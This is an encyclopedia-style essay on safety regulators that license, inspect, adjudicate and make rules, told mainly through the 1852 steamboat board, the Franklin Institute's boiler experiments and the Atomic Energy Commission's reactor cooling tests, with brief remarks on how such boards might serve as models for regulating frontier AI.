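# Safety regulators that license, inspect, judge and make rules, and how far they suit advanced AI

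## What a combined-powers licensing board is

A combined-powers board is a permanent public body that licenses, inspects, adjudicates and makes rules for one hazardous industry. Some boards have several voting members and others have a single head; "the board" here means either. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this work for civilian nuclear power, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and airlines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines. Congress built an early version in 1852, after steamboat accidents killed many passengers. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) calls the result "recognizably modern". More recently, people who want public control over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have looked to such bodies as templates. The AI Now Institute, a research group, examined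 the FDA for this purpose.

A combined-powers licensing board holds four powers. A *license* is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it. It can carry conditions, and the board can suspend or revoke it. *Inspection* means that officials with a legal right of access examine a facility, product or record. *Adjudication* means deciding an individual case on evidence, such as a contested license, a suspension or a penalty. *Rulemaking* means issuing general rules with the force of law, under powers delegated by the legislature. These powers overlap somewhat. American administrative law, for instance, counts granting a license as a kind of adjudication, since it settles one applicant's case. But a legislature can grant each power separately, and legislatures often have, so it is useful to distinguish them.

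### One plant, from application to new rule

Suppose a company wants to build a plant that makes chlorine and stores it as a liquid under pressure, in a country where a board licenses every such plant. (The plant, the board and all the numbers are invented.)

The company applies by filing drawings of the tanks, the specification of the twenty relief valves that open if pressure climbs too high, an estimate of how far a cloud would drift after the worst credible leak, and an emergency plan. The board's engineers review the file and send back questions. Two of the company's answers are weak, so the board grants the license with conditions. The plant may hold at most 400 tonnes. It must test every relief valve once a year, report any unplanned release within a day, and keep its test records where an inspector can read them.

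In the third year an inspector arrives without notice and compares the valve log with the valves. Four of the twenty valves have gone twenty-six months without a test. The inspector asks the operators to remove one and finds that corrosion has jammed it shut. The board's staff issue a notice of violation, propose a fine, and limit the plant to 100 tonnes until it has replaced all four.

The company contests the fine. An official who had no part in the inspection hears both sides, because the board's rules keep the staff who investigate or argue a case away from the officials who decide it (lawyers call this separation of functions). The company's own metallurgist testifies that traces of moisture attack the alloy in these valves and can jam them within eight or nine months. The official finds that the company broke its license, halves the fine because the company replaced the valves quickly,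 and includes the finding about the alloy in the decision. That finding matters more than the fine because, if the metallurgist is right, the yearly test the board had ordered was not frequent enough.

The staff now pull the files of the other thirty licensed plants. Nine use the same alloy, and inspectors visit all nine and find jammed valves at two. The board publishes a draft rule that bans the alloy, and operators and valve makers send comments. One maker supplies test data showing that a lined version holds up. The final rule allows lined valves and requires all relief valves to be tested every six months. The next applicant must meet the rule before building anything, inspectors add it to their checklist, and nobody at the next hearing has to prove again that the unlined alloy is dangerous.

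Each power supplies what the next one needs. The license sets out specific commitments for inspectors to check. Inspectors find facts that the operator did not report and may not have known. At the hearing, an opponent with a financial stake in finding flaws tests those facts. The board then turns the lessons that hold up into a rule, which applies to plants where nothing has gone wrong yet and changes what the board asks of the next applicant. Removing any one power weakens the process in a predictable way. Without inspections, a licensing board would know only what applicants chose to file. If it could inspect but not make rules, it would have to win the same argument at each plant.

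The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which vets companies' disclosures before they may sell securities to the public, used its powers together in this way. James Landis, a law professor who had chaired the commission, describes in his 1938 lecture *Administrative Policies and the Courts* how staff who examined a filing and suspected it was false would investigate quietly, then open proceedings to block it. Promoters learned to withdraw the filing at that point, which kept the fraud off the public record. The commission responded with a rule that nobody could withdraw a filing without its consent, and it refused consent where it had reasonable ground to suspect deliberate, material misstatements. Outside courts can stop such a process as well as oversee it. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to refuse a withdrawal while the filing was not yet in effect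 and no securities had been sold.

### Other ways to control the same hazard

A legislature can act against chlorine leaks without a board. The useful way to compare the alternatives is to ask who would have found the jammed valve under each one before the tank overheated.

Civil liability makes the company pay its neighbors after a leak. This works tolerably well when the harm is modest, the cause is easy to trace and the company can pay. But a leak that spreads over a town could cause more damage than the whole company is worth, and beyond that point the risk of even greater damage gives the owners no more reason to test valves. Usually, nobody can sue over a jammed valve that hasn't hurt anyone. Criminal convictions can also be hard to win before anyone is harmed. Landis thought they were doubtful in the SEC's cases because vigilant officials had caught the false filings before anyone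 lost money, and a prosecutor with a corroded valve and no victims would have much the same difficulty persuading a jury.

Without requiring a license, the law could still set published standards, such as yearly valve tests, and fine companies that skip them. But officials would then have to find the plants, and a plant could start up before anyone had looked at it. Under a licensing system, the company has to come forward and persuade officials before it can operate. The AI Now Institute traces the FDA's strength to this requirement, because a company cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas a very large firm may treat a fine as a routine expense.

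Insurance is the alternative most like a board. Insurers employ engineers, see many plants and can refuse cover. American boiler insurers have inspected their customers' boilers since the 1860s, and an insurer might well have found the valve. But an insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit, and it has no power over a plant that buys cover elsewhere. Self-regulation through an industry association uses the knowledge of the people who know the equipment best, and members may tell one another things they would hide from an official. The association can expel a member but cannot close a plant, and the worst operator may never have joined.

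Countries usually combine these methods. An American reactor operator holds a license, must carry insurance, and is also evaluated by an industry body. The board adds the legal power to stop the activity, combined with a view of all operators.

### Landis for joining the powers, the Brownlow Committee against

Combining these powers in one agency conflicts with an old constitutional idea that different people should make the law, carry it out and judge cases under it. But vLex's *Regulatory Agencies* says that regulatory agencies normally do all three, and traces the national pattern to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. Fifty years later there were more than a dozen independent commissions, and people were arguing fiercely about whether they should exist.

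Landis gave the classic defense of combining powers in one agency in *The Administrative Process* (1938), the book of his Yale lectures. He had helped design the SEC and had sat on the Federal Trade Commission, so he was defending a kind of agency he had helped run. He argued that someone responsible for the condition of a whole industry faces the same problems as a large company's directors, and that no company splits policy, supervision and discipline among three bodies that do not work together. Government should therefore "follow the industrial rather than the political analogue" (quoted in Sagy 2014, *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*).

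The second step is about which institutions are competent to do what. Courts take every kind of case and cannot watch one problem for years. They depend on the parties for their evidence, and different courts reach different answers. Landis used railroad rates as his example. A judge deciding whether one shipper had paid one railroad too much never had to consider how such rulings affected the railroad's total revenue. Legislatures then tried to set rates by statute, found the work too technical, and created commissions. When the Supreme Court later insisted that judges decide for themselves what a utility's property was worth, rate regulation slowed, with delays of ten or fifteen years. The record in one New York telephone case ran to 36,893 pages, not counting exhibits.

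Landis argued that combining powers inside an agency does not free it from outside checks, because the legislature, the courts and the executive all keep some control over it. According to Gordon's summary of the book in *Landis, James M. (1899–1964)*, he thought the real danger was lethargic enforcement rather than the abuse people feared. He also doubted that removing the judges from the agency would prevent much harm, since in most cases the prosecution itself does the damage, whatever the final decision.

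The case against combining these powers came a year earlier, from a committee that Franklin Roosevelt had appointed to study the organization of the executive branch, known as the Brownlow Committee after its chairman, Louis Brownlow. Its 1937 report, which Teaching American History reprints in *Excerpts from the President’s Committee on Administrative Management*, is famous for calling the independent commissions a headless "fourth branch" of the government. The phrase has rather obscured the reasoning behind it. A commission makes policy, and in a democracy policy-makers should answer to an elected president. But it also judges cases, and judges should answer to no politician. If a commission is independent, nobody whom voters can remove is responsible for its policy, but making it answerable exposes its judgments to political pressure. The committee stressed that honest and competent service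 by the commissioners did not answer this objection.

Another objection was that the same commissioners both prosecute and judge. When they decide that a case should go forward and later decide who wins, their ruling looks like a defense of what they already thought. Even sympathizers took this objection seriously. Sagy quotes Louis Jaffe, a leading scholar of administrative law, who in 1955 called the combination of prosecuting and judging the system's most acute problem. Bendor and Yadin make a modern version of the objection in *Regulation and the Separation of Powers*, arguing that agencies hold all three governmental functions with almost no supervision from the other branches.

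The committee's remedy, milder than its rhetoric, was to place each agency inside a department and split it in two. An administrative section, answerable to the president, would write the rules, investigate, start cases and prepare the record. A judicial section, whose members would serve long terms and could be removed only for causes stated in the statute, would decide cases on that record. Landis objected that a department head with many other duties could not really supervise a bureau, and that the bureau chief who did run it would escape public view.

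The plan would have left most of the circuit intact at the chlorine plant. Rules and investigations would stay together in one section, and licensing could stay with them. Only the hearing would move, and the staff could read the finding about the alloy just as well if its author worked in another building. For a safety regulator, Landis's argument is therefore strong for joining licensing, inspection and rulemaking, but much weaker for keeping the judges in the same agency. His comparison with a company also fits such a regulator better than it fits government at large. Jaffe rejected the comparison because government serves many interests while a company has one purpose, but a board with one hazard to control is closer to a company.

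Landis's faith in expertise has held up less well. Sagy finds two incompatible ideas of the expert in the book, a far-sighted manager who barely reads the statute and an official of average ability who needs a routine. The inspector with the valve log is the second kind, and safety may depend more on that kind. Landis himself grew less sure about the agencies and criticized them at length in his 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy. Cuéllar (2015) notes in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* that Landis also came to accept a broader view of presidential power. Landis had hoped that judges would come to trust agencies on questions of law as they did on questions of fact. In 2024, as the AI Now Institute recounts, the Supreme Court instead ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

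### Which body holds which power

Few real bodies match the pure type.

| Body | Licenses | Inspects | Adjudicates | Makes rules | Departure from the pure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat board (1852) | Yes: vessels, pilots, engineers | Yes | Partly: could revoke licenses; courts imposed fines | Yes, within a detailed statute | Local inspectors issued the licenses; Congress wrote many technical limits itself |
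| Atomic Energy Commission, AEC (1946–1975) | Yes, private reactors from 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Also promoted nuclear power and made weapons |
| NRC (since 1975) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through hearing boards under the commission | Yes | Many states license radioactive materials by agreement; reactors stay with the NRC |
| FAA (since 1958) | Yes: designs, airlines, pilots | Yes, with company employees doing many design checks | Partly: a separate transportation safety board hears appeals over certificates | Yes | Single head; the same separate board investigates accidents |
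| FDA | Yes: approves new drugs before sale | Yes | Partly: can refuse or withdraw approval and ban individuals; needs a court to seize goods | Yes | Single head, inside the health department |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain (statutory body since 2014) | Yes: nuclear sites | Yes | Little: issues enforcement notices; tribunals hear appeals and courts punish | No: ministers make regulations | Attaches conditions to licenses in place of rules |
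| Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan (since 2012) | Yes | Yes | Partly: can suspend or revoke permits; courts punish | Yes | Attached to the environment ministry |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest to a combined-powers licensing board. According to *Creation and authority* (1987), a section of the NRC's own regulations, a 1974 act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and transferred all its licensing and related regulatory functions, including those of its hearing panel, to the five-member NRC. The AEC's work promoting nuclear energy went elsewhere.

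All seven bodies license and inspect. Adjudication is the power most often held partly outside the body, roughly as the Brownlow Committee wanted. Britain's nuclear regulator is unusual because it cannot issue regulations. Instead, it writes a standard set of conditions into every site license, so changing the set affects every operator much as a rule would. This works only on operators who already need a license.

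## The steamboat board of 1852, the first full example

The steamboat board, the oldest of these bodies, replaced a law that required inspections but created no agency to do them. Boilers had been bursting on American steamboats since 1816. After several deadly explosions in 1837 and early 1838, Congress passed that law, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Every steamboat owner had to take out a new license and, to keep it, produce certificates showing that the hull had passed inspection within the past year and the boilers within the past six months. An owner who wanted a certificate asked a federal district judge to name someone competent, then paid that person five dollars for examining the hull and five more for the boilers. The inspector certified that the boat was seaworthy and the boilers "sound and fit for use", and the law let the inspector decide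 what that meant.

In the 1838 Act, Congress required limited inspection but relied mostly on criminal law and civil liability after a disaster. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years at hard labor. In a lawsuit, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

Ten years later Congress asked Edmund Burke, the commissioner of patents, whether changes to patent law might encourage inventors to solve the problem. According to Mashaw, inventors had by then patented more than four hundred safety devices, and Burke concluded in his 1848 report that a lack of inventions was not the problem. Customs collectors and others he surveyed about the 1838 Act told him that judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors. Almost nobody understood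 both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick an inspector who knew least about the worst part of the boat. A steamboat also passed through many districts, so its captain had many inspectors to choose from, and they competed for the fee.

The criminal penalties did little better. Burke counted only 18 federal prosecutions in the Act's first decade. Eight ended in acquittal or dismissal, nine ended in conviction, and one was still undecided. Six of the nine convicted defendants had their penalties wholly or partly remitted. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for an ordinary mistake. Burke's informants said the negligence rule was so harsh that it had driven respectable owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones.

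Congress had also put a few technical requirements into the Act. Some were wrong, and only Congress could correct them. The Act required engineers to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off explosions under some conditions. It also required iron rods or chains instead of rope for steering, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

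Burke wanted the government to train and license engineers, but otherwise he trusted liability and insurance. He thought the families of dead passengers should be able to sue, shareholders should have to pay, and insurers would insist on safer boats. It was doubtful that insurers would do this, since they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842. Congress chose direct regulation instead. On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* was wrecked while racing another boat on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least seventy people died. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, points out that the new law followed 33 days later. A Senate committee had already recommended many of the law's technical provisions in 1840.

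### What the 1852 Act set up

The Steamboat Act of August 30, 1852 ended the system of appointing inspectors on request. In each of 25 customs districts, the customs collector, the federal judge and a supervising inspector chose two salaried inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, subject to the Treasury secretary's approval. These two formed the local board. The president, with the Senate's consent, appointed nine supervising inspectors over the local boards. Each oversaw a region, and all nine met at least once a year to make rules. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the customs collector. An inspector who took any other fee lost the job and could go to prison.

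A steamer could not lawfully carry passengers until the local board had examined it and sworn to a detailed certificate that listed even the fire buckets and axes. Engineers and pilots now needed federal licenses too, renewed every year. Congress told inspectors to consider an engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience and decide whether the person was safe to employ, rather than adopting the strict examination Burke had wanted. But the license gave inspectors a practical penalty, because they could revoke it on proof of negligence or lack of skill, without persuading a jury that anyone had committed manslaughter.

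The main check on a boiler was a pressure test with cold water. Inspectors filled the boiler and pumped the pressure above its working level. They used water because a boiler that fails under water pressure does far less damage than one full of steam. Mashaw's article gives two conflicting figures for the safety margin because the 1852 Act set different ratios for two kinds of boiler.

High-pressure boilers were tested at 1.5 times their working pressure. The standard was a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, which could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch and so had to withstand 165. Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with this one. A low-pressure boiler could work at up to three quarters of its test pressure, so the test was only 1.33 times the working pressure. If it withstood 40 pounds, it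 could work at 30. Inspectors who distrusted such a boiler's construction or material could set a lower limit, but had to give specific reasons on the certificate. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that had run boiler experiments for the Treasury in the 1830s, had recommended testing at three times the working pressure. Mashaw found no scientific evidence for the lower figure.

Annual tests would not catch a boiler that deteriorated between tests. Local inspectors therefore had to examine boats as they came and went, often enough to detect neglect, and could do so without notice. When they found a defect, they told the master in writing what to repair. A master who sailed without making the repair became liable, along with the owner, for any harm to passengers that the defect caused. Engineers and pilots also had to point out defects to the inspectors or lose their licenses.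 This gave the people who knew the machinery best a personal reason to report defects, at least if they thought their failure to report might be discovered.

Before suspending or revoking a license, the local board gave the accused time to prepare and heard witnesses under oath. Like a court, it could compel witnesses to attend. Inspectors who refused to certify a boat had to give their reasons in a signed statement. Mashaw found no earlier national statute that required written reasons for an administrative decision. A pilot, engineer or owner who lost had thirty days to appeal to the supervising inspector, who decided both the facts and the law afresh. Courts still imposed the fines. The Act did not stop the same two inspectors from investigating an accident and then deciding who was to blame.

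Congress also answered Burke's complaint about captains who shopped for a lenient inspector. Inspectors in one district could not relax a repair order made in another, and they could not license someone whom another board had rejected as unfit. Once a board refused a boat a certificate, no board could inspect it again until the owner had fixed the problems. So that inspectors would know about decisions made at other ports, customs collectors had to send one another the names of everyone who had received, lost or been refused a license, and of boats whose owners had ignored repair orders. Only distant San Francisco was left out of the exchange.

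The board's power to make rules was narrower than its other powers. Congress fixed many details itself, such as the number of lifeboats. The supervising inspectors could issue rules for how steamers should pass one another, and a pilot who broke these owed a $30 penalty. Apart from that, the Act authorized rules "for their own conduct and that of the several boards of inspectors". These rules were addressed to officials, but owners had to take them seriously because an inspector following them could refuse the certificate.

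### The first year

The Senate confirmed the first seven supervising inspectors five days after the Act passed. Several came from the steamboat business. John Shallcross of Louisville, the board's first president, had been a captain and had inspected hulls for insurers. William Burnett of Boston had been acquitted of manslaughter after fifteen passengers drowned in an accident during a steamboat race in 1845. Congress had no established engineering profession to recruit from, so it had little choice but to use people from the trade, but it barred inspectors from any case in which they or a business associate had a stake.

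The board first met in Washington on October 27, 1852. Within a week it had approved forms for the licenses and certificates, adopted its first rules on piloting and inspection, and drawn the boundaries of the nine regions, which Congress had not set. The members hesitated only once, over whether they could tell local inspectors how to work out a boat's passenger limit. They asked the attorney general, who replied two days later that a rule was surely prudent, since otherwise each local board would use its own method. At a second meeting, in New York in December, the board specified the floor space each passenger should have and the size of the berths.

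Licensing of engineers and pilots could begin as soon as the Act passed. Most of the other provisions took effect on January 1, 1853, on the western rivers and the Gulf coast, and on March 1 elsewhere. So the board had a working set of rules before most of the Act applied. Some owners could not get the required equipment in time, and Congress let inspectors give another ninety days to owners who were not at fault for the delay.

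In March 1853 the *Baltimore Sun* reported what it called the first disciplinary decision under the new law. Two steamers, the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh*, had collided in fog on the Ohio River. The local board at Cincinnati took sworn evidence and found that the crews had tried hard to avoid the collision. But the rules from the Washington meeting required pilots in fog to ring their bells and blow their whistles at least every two minutes, and these pilots had not done so consistently. The inspectors suspended the pilots' licenses, but only for a short time because the rules were new and not yet well understood. They warned that later offenders would be treated more harshly.

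A manslaughter prosecution under the 1838 Act would have required a death and a jury willing to blame crews who had tried to prevent it. The Cincinnati board only had to find that the pilots had broken a specific rule. The *Sun* had printed the piloting rules the previous November, so other pilots who read about the decision could learn what the rules meant in practice.

Inspectors soon found gaps in the rules. Local boards were using different standards to license pilots, so in August 1853 the supervising inspectors required each pilot to get the approval of every local board along the route. They also told local boards to require spark arresters on wood-burning boats and a notice in every stateroom explaining where the life preservers were and how to use them. Inspectors were fairly lenient in these months. They usually reported a violation to federal prosecutors only if it continued after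 a warning, and they often gave a weak applicant a lower grade of license instead of none.

### Exempt boats, low pay and the pilots' association

The 1852 Act covered only steamers that carried passengers, and it exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats, and canal steamers of up to 150 tons. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853) misreported the last exemption as covering every steamer under 150 tons. Because of these exemptions, a licensed pilot who followed the passing rules could still meet a tug whose pilot had no license. The board thought exempt boats might be adding to the number of collisions and asked Congress to include them. It also wanted a law requiring all vessels to carry lights.

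The board could not solve this by making rules, since it had no power to widen its own jurisdiction. In 1856 it spent an entire special meeting in Washington trying to persuade Congress to widen it, and drafted a bill of 28 sections. Congress had not acted by 1860. It brought ferries, tugs and canal boats under inspection in 1864, and freight boats in 1866.

Low pay was another weakness. In its first annual report the board complained that some local salaries were too low to attract or keep competent people. An inspector in Vermont earned only $200 a year, though the job did not have to be full time. Congress raised some salaries in *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* (1866). Larger increases came in the 1870s and appear in *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, the section of the federal code that collected the steamboat laws.

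| Annual salary of each inspector | 1852 | 1866 | 1870s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | $200 | $300 | $800 |
| Norfolk, Virginia | $300 | $300 | $1,200 |
| Boston | $800 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| New York | $2,000 | $1,500 or $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Supervising inspectors | $1,500 | $2,000 (Pacific coast: $2,500) | $3,000 |

Licensing also created groups with an interest in who else got a license. In the first year, an association of engineers in Cincinnati asked that local boards grant or refuse licenses according to examinations held by the engineers' own societies. The board declined, replying that applicants could submit any evidence they liked, but that the power to judge it "must be and remain in the Inspectors".

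The pilots were more successful. In *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), Mark Twain, a former Mississippi pilot, described how the Pilots' Benevolent Association gradually took over the trade. He wrote that federal law required two licensed pilots to sign each new pilot's application. Once every licensed pilot belonged to the association, nobody outside it could sign, and its members decided who could enter the profession. The 1852 Act contains no such requirement, so if Twain remembered correctly, it probably came from the inspectors' own rules or habits. Asking working pilots to vouch for newcomers would have been a sensible way to judge skill when inspectors had no standard examination, but it gave those pilots control over their future competitors.

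This was a kind of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, although here the workers benefited at the expense of the boat owners. Congress responded in the 1866 Act by penalizing pilots and engineers who unreasonably refused to serve on a boat, and pilots who kept learners out of the pilothouse. Offenders lost their licenses and owed the injured party $300. Congress also barred members of associations of pilots, engineers, masters or owners from working as inspectors.

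### The *Sultana*

On April 27, 1865, a boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. Inspectors had certified the boat for 376 passengers. Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that about 2,300 people were aboard and more than 1,500 died. *Boiler Wrecks* gives more than 2,400 passengers and over 1,700 deaths.

*Boiler Wrecks* blames fragmented enforcement and the lack of a central regulator. That explanation does not fit the passenger limit very well. The inspectors had set one and the operators ignored it, which is why the inspection service escaped blame. The weakness was in enforcing the limit. Under the 1852 Act, a master who took too many passengers forfeited their fares plus ten dollars for each extra person. For the *Sultana* that would have come to roughly $19,000 plus fares, but only if somebody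 sued. The Act required inspectors and customs officers to enforce the law against departing boats, but gave them no explicit power to hold an overloaded one at the wharf.

The boiler had also needed repair. A boilermaker at first refused to patch it without doing more extensive work, but gave in when the boat's crew pressed him. The Act did not expressly require an inspector to approve a repair the crew arranged between annual inspections. It relied on the licensed engineer to point out the defect, and an engineer who did so might have stopped his own boat from sailing.

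### The repairs of 1871

Congress rebuilt the system in *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board of Vessels* (1871). The system now covered nearly all steamers on the country's shared waterways, except government vessels, foreign vessels and canal boats. Captains and chief mates had to be licensed, so inspectors could now discipline the person in command as well as the pilot and engineer. Boilers had to have gauges that recorded the highest pressure reached and every time it exceeded the limit. Inspectors locked these gauges away from the crew, so an engineer could no longer expect to hide running the boiler too hard between ports.

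The 1852 Act already provided for passenger limits on long voyages, although *Boiler Wrecks* presents them as an addition of 1871. The 1871 law extended them to every passenger steamer except ferries. It kept the penalty of ten dollars a head, so a master still paid nothing extra for overloading unless somebody sued. Congress also put a stricter fog rule into the statute. Steamers in fog had to sound their whistles at least once a minute, instead of once every two minutes under the board's rule in the *Fall City* case.

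The larger change was in who controlled the board. In 1852 Congress had placed it in the Treasury but given the secretary no general power to supervise it or write its rules. The supervising inspectors were still not independent in the modern legal sense, because the Act gave them neither fixed terms nor for-cause removal protection, which would have let the president dismiss them only for stated misconduct or neglect. Mashaw therefore presumes that the president could remove them at will.

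In practice, Mashaw found, the board mostly acted independently of the Treasury secretary. Its records show almost no contact with the secretary's office after 1855, and in 1860 it turned down the secretary's request to redraw the districts. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), which draws largely on letters in the Treasury's files, gives a rather different impression. By 1855 the department had installed the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn engineers of danger in the boiler, on hundreds of steamboats. The guard apparently worked badly. Engineers resented it as a threat to their control of the machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. So the Treasury's influence was probably greater than the board's records suggest.

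In 1871 Congress made the secretary's authority explicit. It created a supervising inspector-general, under the secretary's direction, to preside over the board and make enforcement uniform. The board could now issue all the rules needed to carry out the Act's safety provisions. These rules had the force of law for owners and crews as well as inspectors, but only after the secretary approved them.

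## How boards produced knowledge that operators lacked

A board that can write binding rules, as the steamboat board could after 1871, still has to find out what the rules should require. It can learn a great deal about frequent faults from operators, who run the machinery every day. But operators tend to know much less about the rare failures that kill people, and they have reasons not to find out more.

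### Why operators learn too little on their own

Suppose a type of serious event happens on average once in every 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If such events are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of at least one in *n* reactor-years is 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000). An owner with 40 reactor-years of operation has about a 4% chance of having had one, while an industry with 2,000 has about an 86% chance.

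One event can look like a fluke, and often only a second suggests a fault in the design. The industry has about a 59% chance of having seen at least two events, while the owner's chance is below 0.1%. A clean record is also weak evidence that the owner's plant is safe. A plant ten times as dangerous as the others would still have a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 reactor-years without an event, so its owner could sincerely believe it was safe and be badly wrong.

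Owners could pool what they know, but each has a reason to leave the work to others. If a test costs $10 million and would save each of fifty owners $1 million in expected losses, it is worth $50 million to the industry, but no owner would pay for it alone. The finding is also hard to sell, because a buyer who has heard enough to judge it no longer needs to buy it. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one company's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it.

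A company can also lose money by discovering a flaw in its own product, whether a valve, a drug or an AI model. It may have to stop selling the product, pay for repairs, and hand the finding to the lawyers of people the product has hurt. A rival whose product has the same flaw, but who never looked for it, avoids these losses for now.

This reasoning predicts some safety knowledge, but too little. A manufacturer that sells one design to many owners sees more than any one of them. Craftsmen also learn from experience, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) credits boilermakers and engineers with decades of small improvements to steamboats. But trial and error is a slow way to learn when each error is an explosion. A government can make applicants test their own products before approval, which yields knowledge about one product at a time. To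 learn about a whole technology, governments have also paid for experiments, done their own research, collected operators' records, and protected people who report mistakes.

### The Franklin Institute blows up boilers

The first of these efforts came two decades before a steamboat board existed. In 1830, groups of two to four people owned more than half of the boats on the western rivers, so most owners could not compare many boilers. Explosions also tended to destroy the evidence of their cause.

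In February 1830 a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into such accidents, and he sent out two investigators. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they insisted that the matter was none of the government's business. Mashaw checked Ingham's letter and found complaints about poor cooperation but no such argument. Even without that argument, owners had a reason to keep quiet, since candor about an accident could only hurt them.

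Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia was studying the same problem. The institute had planned to rely on questionnaires because it could not afford experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments and priced them at about $1,500. The Treasury paid for them with what historians count as the first federal grant for scientific research.

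Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, so that they could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. Some engineers believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The group showed that this did not happen. Others thought that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into steam at enormous pressure. In the tests the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. When the group raised the pressure slowly in the quarry, the boiler exploded just as violently.

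That last result gave future inspectors a reason to look for weak boilers in advance, because it showed that a gradual rise in pressure could burst one. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how iron and copper lost strength as they heated up. The Institute also found a flaw in a safety device that French law required, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt when a boiler got too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable.

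No owner of a boat or two would have paid for this research. But the people who needed the results mostly didn't get them. The Institute published its findings in its own journal in 1836, and Langlois and colleagues report that the separate edition had only 500 copies. Congress left nearly all of the technical proposals out of the 1838 Act. The findings weren't widely printed until 1849, when the government issued 10,000 copies of the patent commissioner's report, which included long extracts.

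Printed warnings about explosions could help only if engineers read them. Bernhardt quotes a captain who saw the steamboat *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in December 1850. The captain wrote that someone had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet on explosions earlier that day, and the engineer had declined it on the grounds that he understood his business. The captain greatly admired the pamphlet's author, Cadwallader Evans, so the story may be slightly exaggerated. Still, it suggests that licensing could give engineers a reason to read such research, because they would have to satisfy an examiner.

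Evans's safety guard, which engineers later resisted, also came partly out of this research. Bernhardt argues that Bache's committee designed its experiments largely around replacing the ordinary safety valve with a device that sensed heat, which would mean that public researchers can favor a particular answer too. The committee never stated this aim in print, so this is an inference, but the effort that went into the alloy makes it plausible.

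Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did. Their statistics give this little support. They found a break in the downward trend in explosions after the 1852 Act, but none when they tested 1848 or 1850. If the 1849 printing had quickly reduced explosions, the 1850 test should have shown a break. A slow spread of knowledge could still explain some of the trend.

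### The Atomic Energy Commission's own experts

When a reactor loses its cooling water, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency core cooling system has to refill the core within a minute or so. The AEC had long treated the containment building around the reactor as the last line of defense if the cooling system failed. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) explains that larger reactors undermined this assumption. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break out of the building. Public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

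Utilities could not learn from experience what would happen if a main pipe broke in a large reactor. They were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the industry had only operated reactors of up to about 200 megawatts, and nobody would deliberately break a main pipe on a working reactor as a test. The designers relied on simplified computer models.

The AEC ran its own tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers electrically heated a model core nine inches long (a real one was 144 inches), let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result showed that the computer programs could be badly wrong about whether the water would arrive, although the model differed from a power reactor in too many ways to show that a real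 system would fail.

AEC officials then tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw them, much as a company might with bad news. The officials were under pressure from utilities to issue licenses, and they wanted the president's support for a new type of reactor. In June 1971 they issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Walker, who was the NRC's own historian, judges that they acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays.

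That same month the AEC stopped funding experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum that the new criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the cooling water channels. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe this in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of a 1974 book that is openly sympathetic to the AEC's critics. But their account relies heavily on testimony and internal memos, and Walker's more guarded account agrees with it on the main points.

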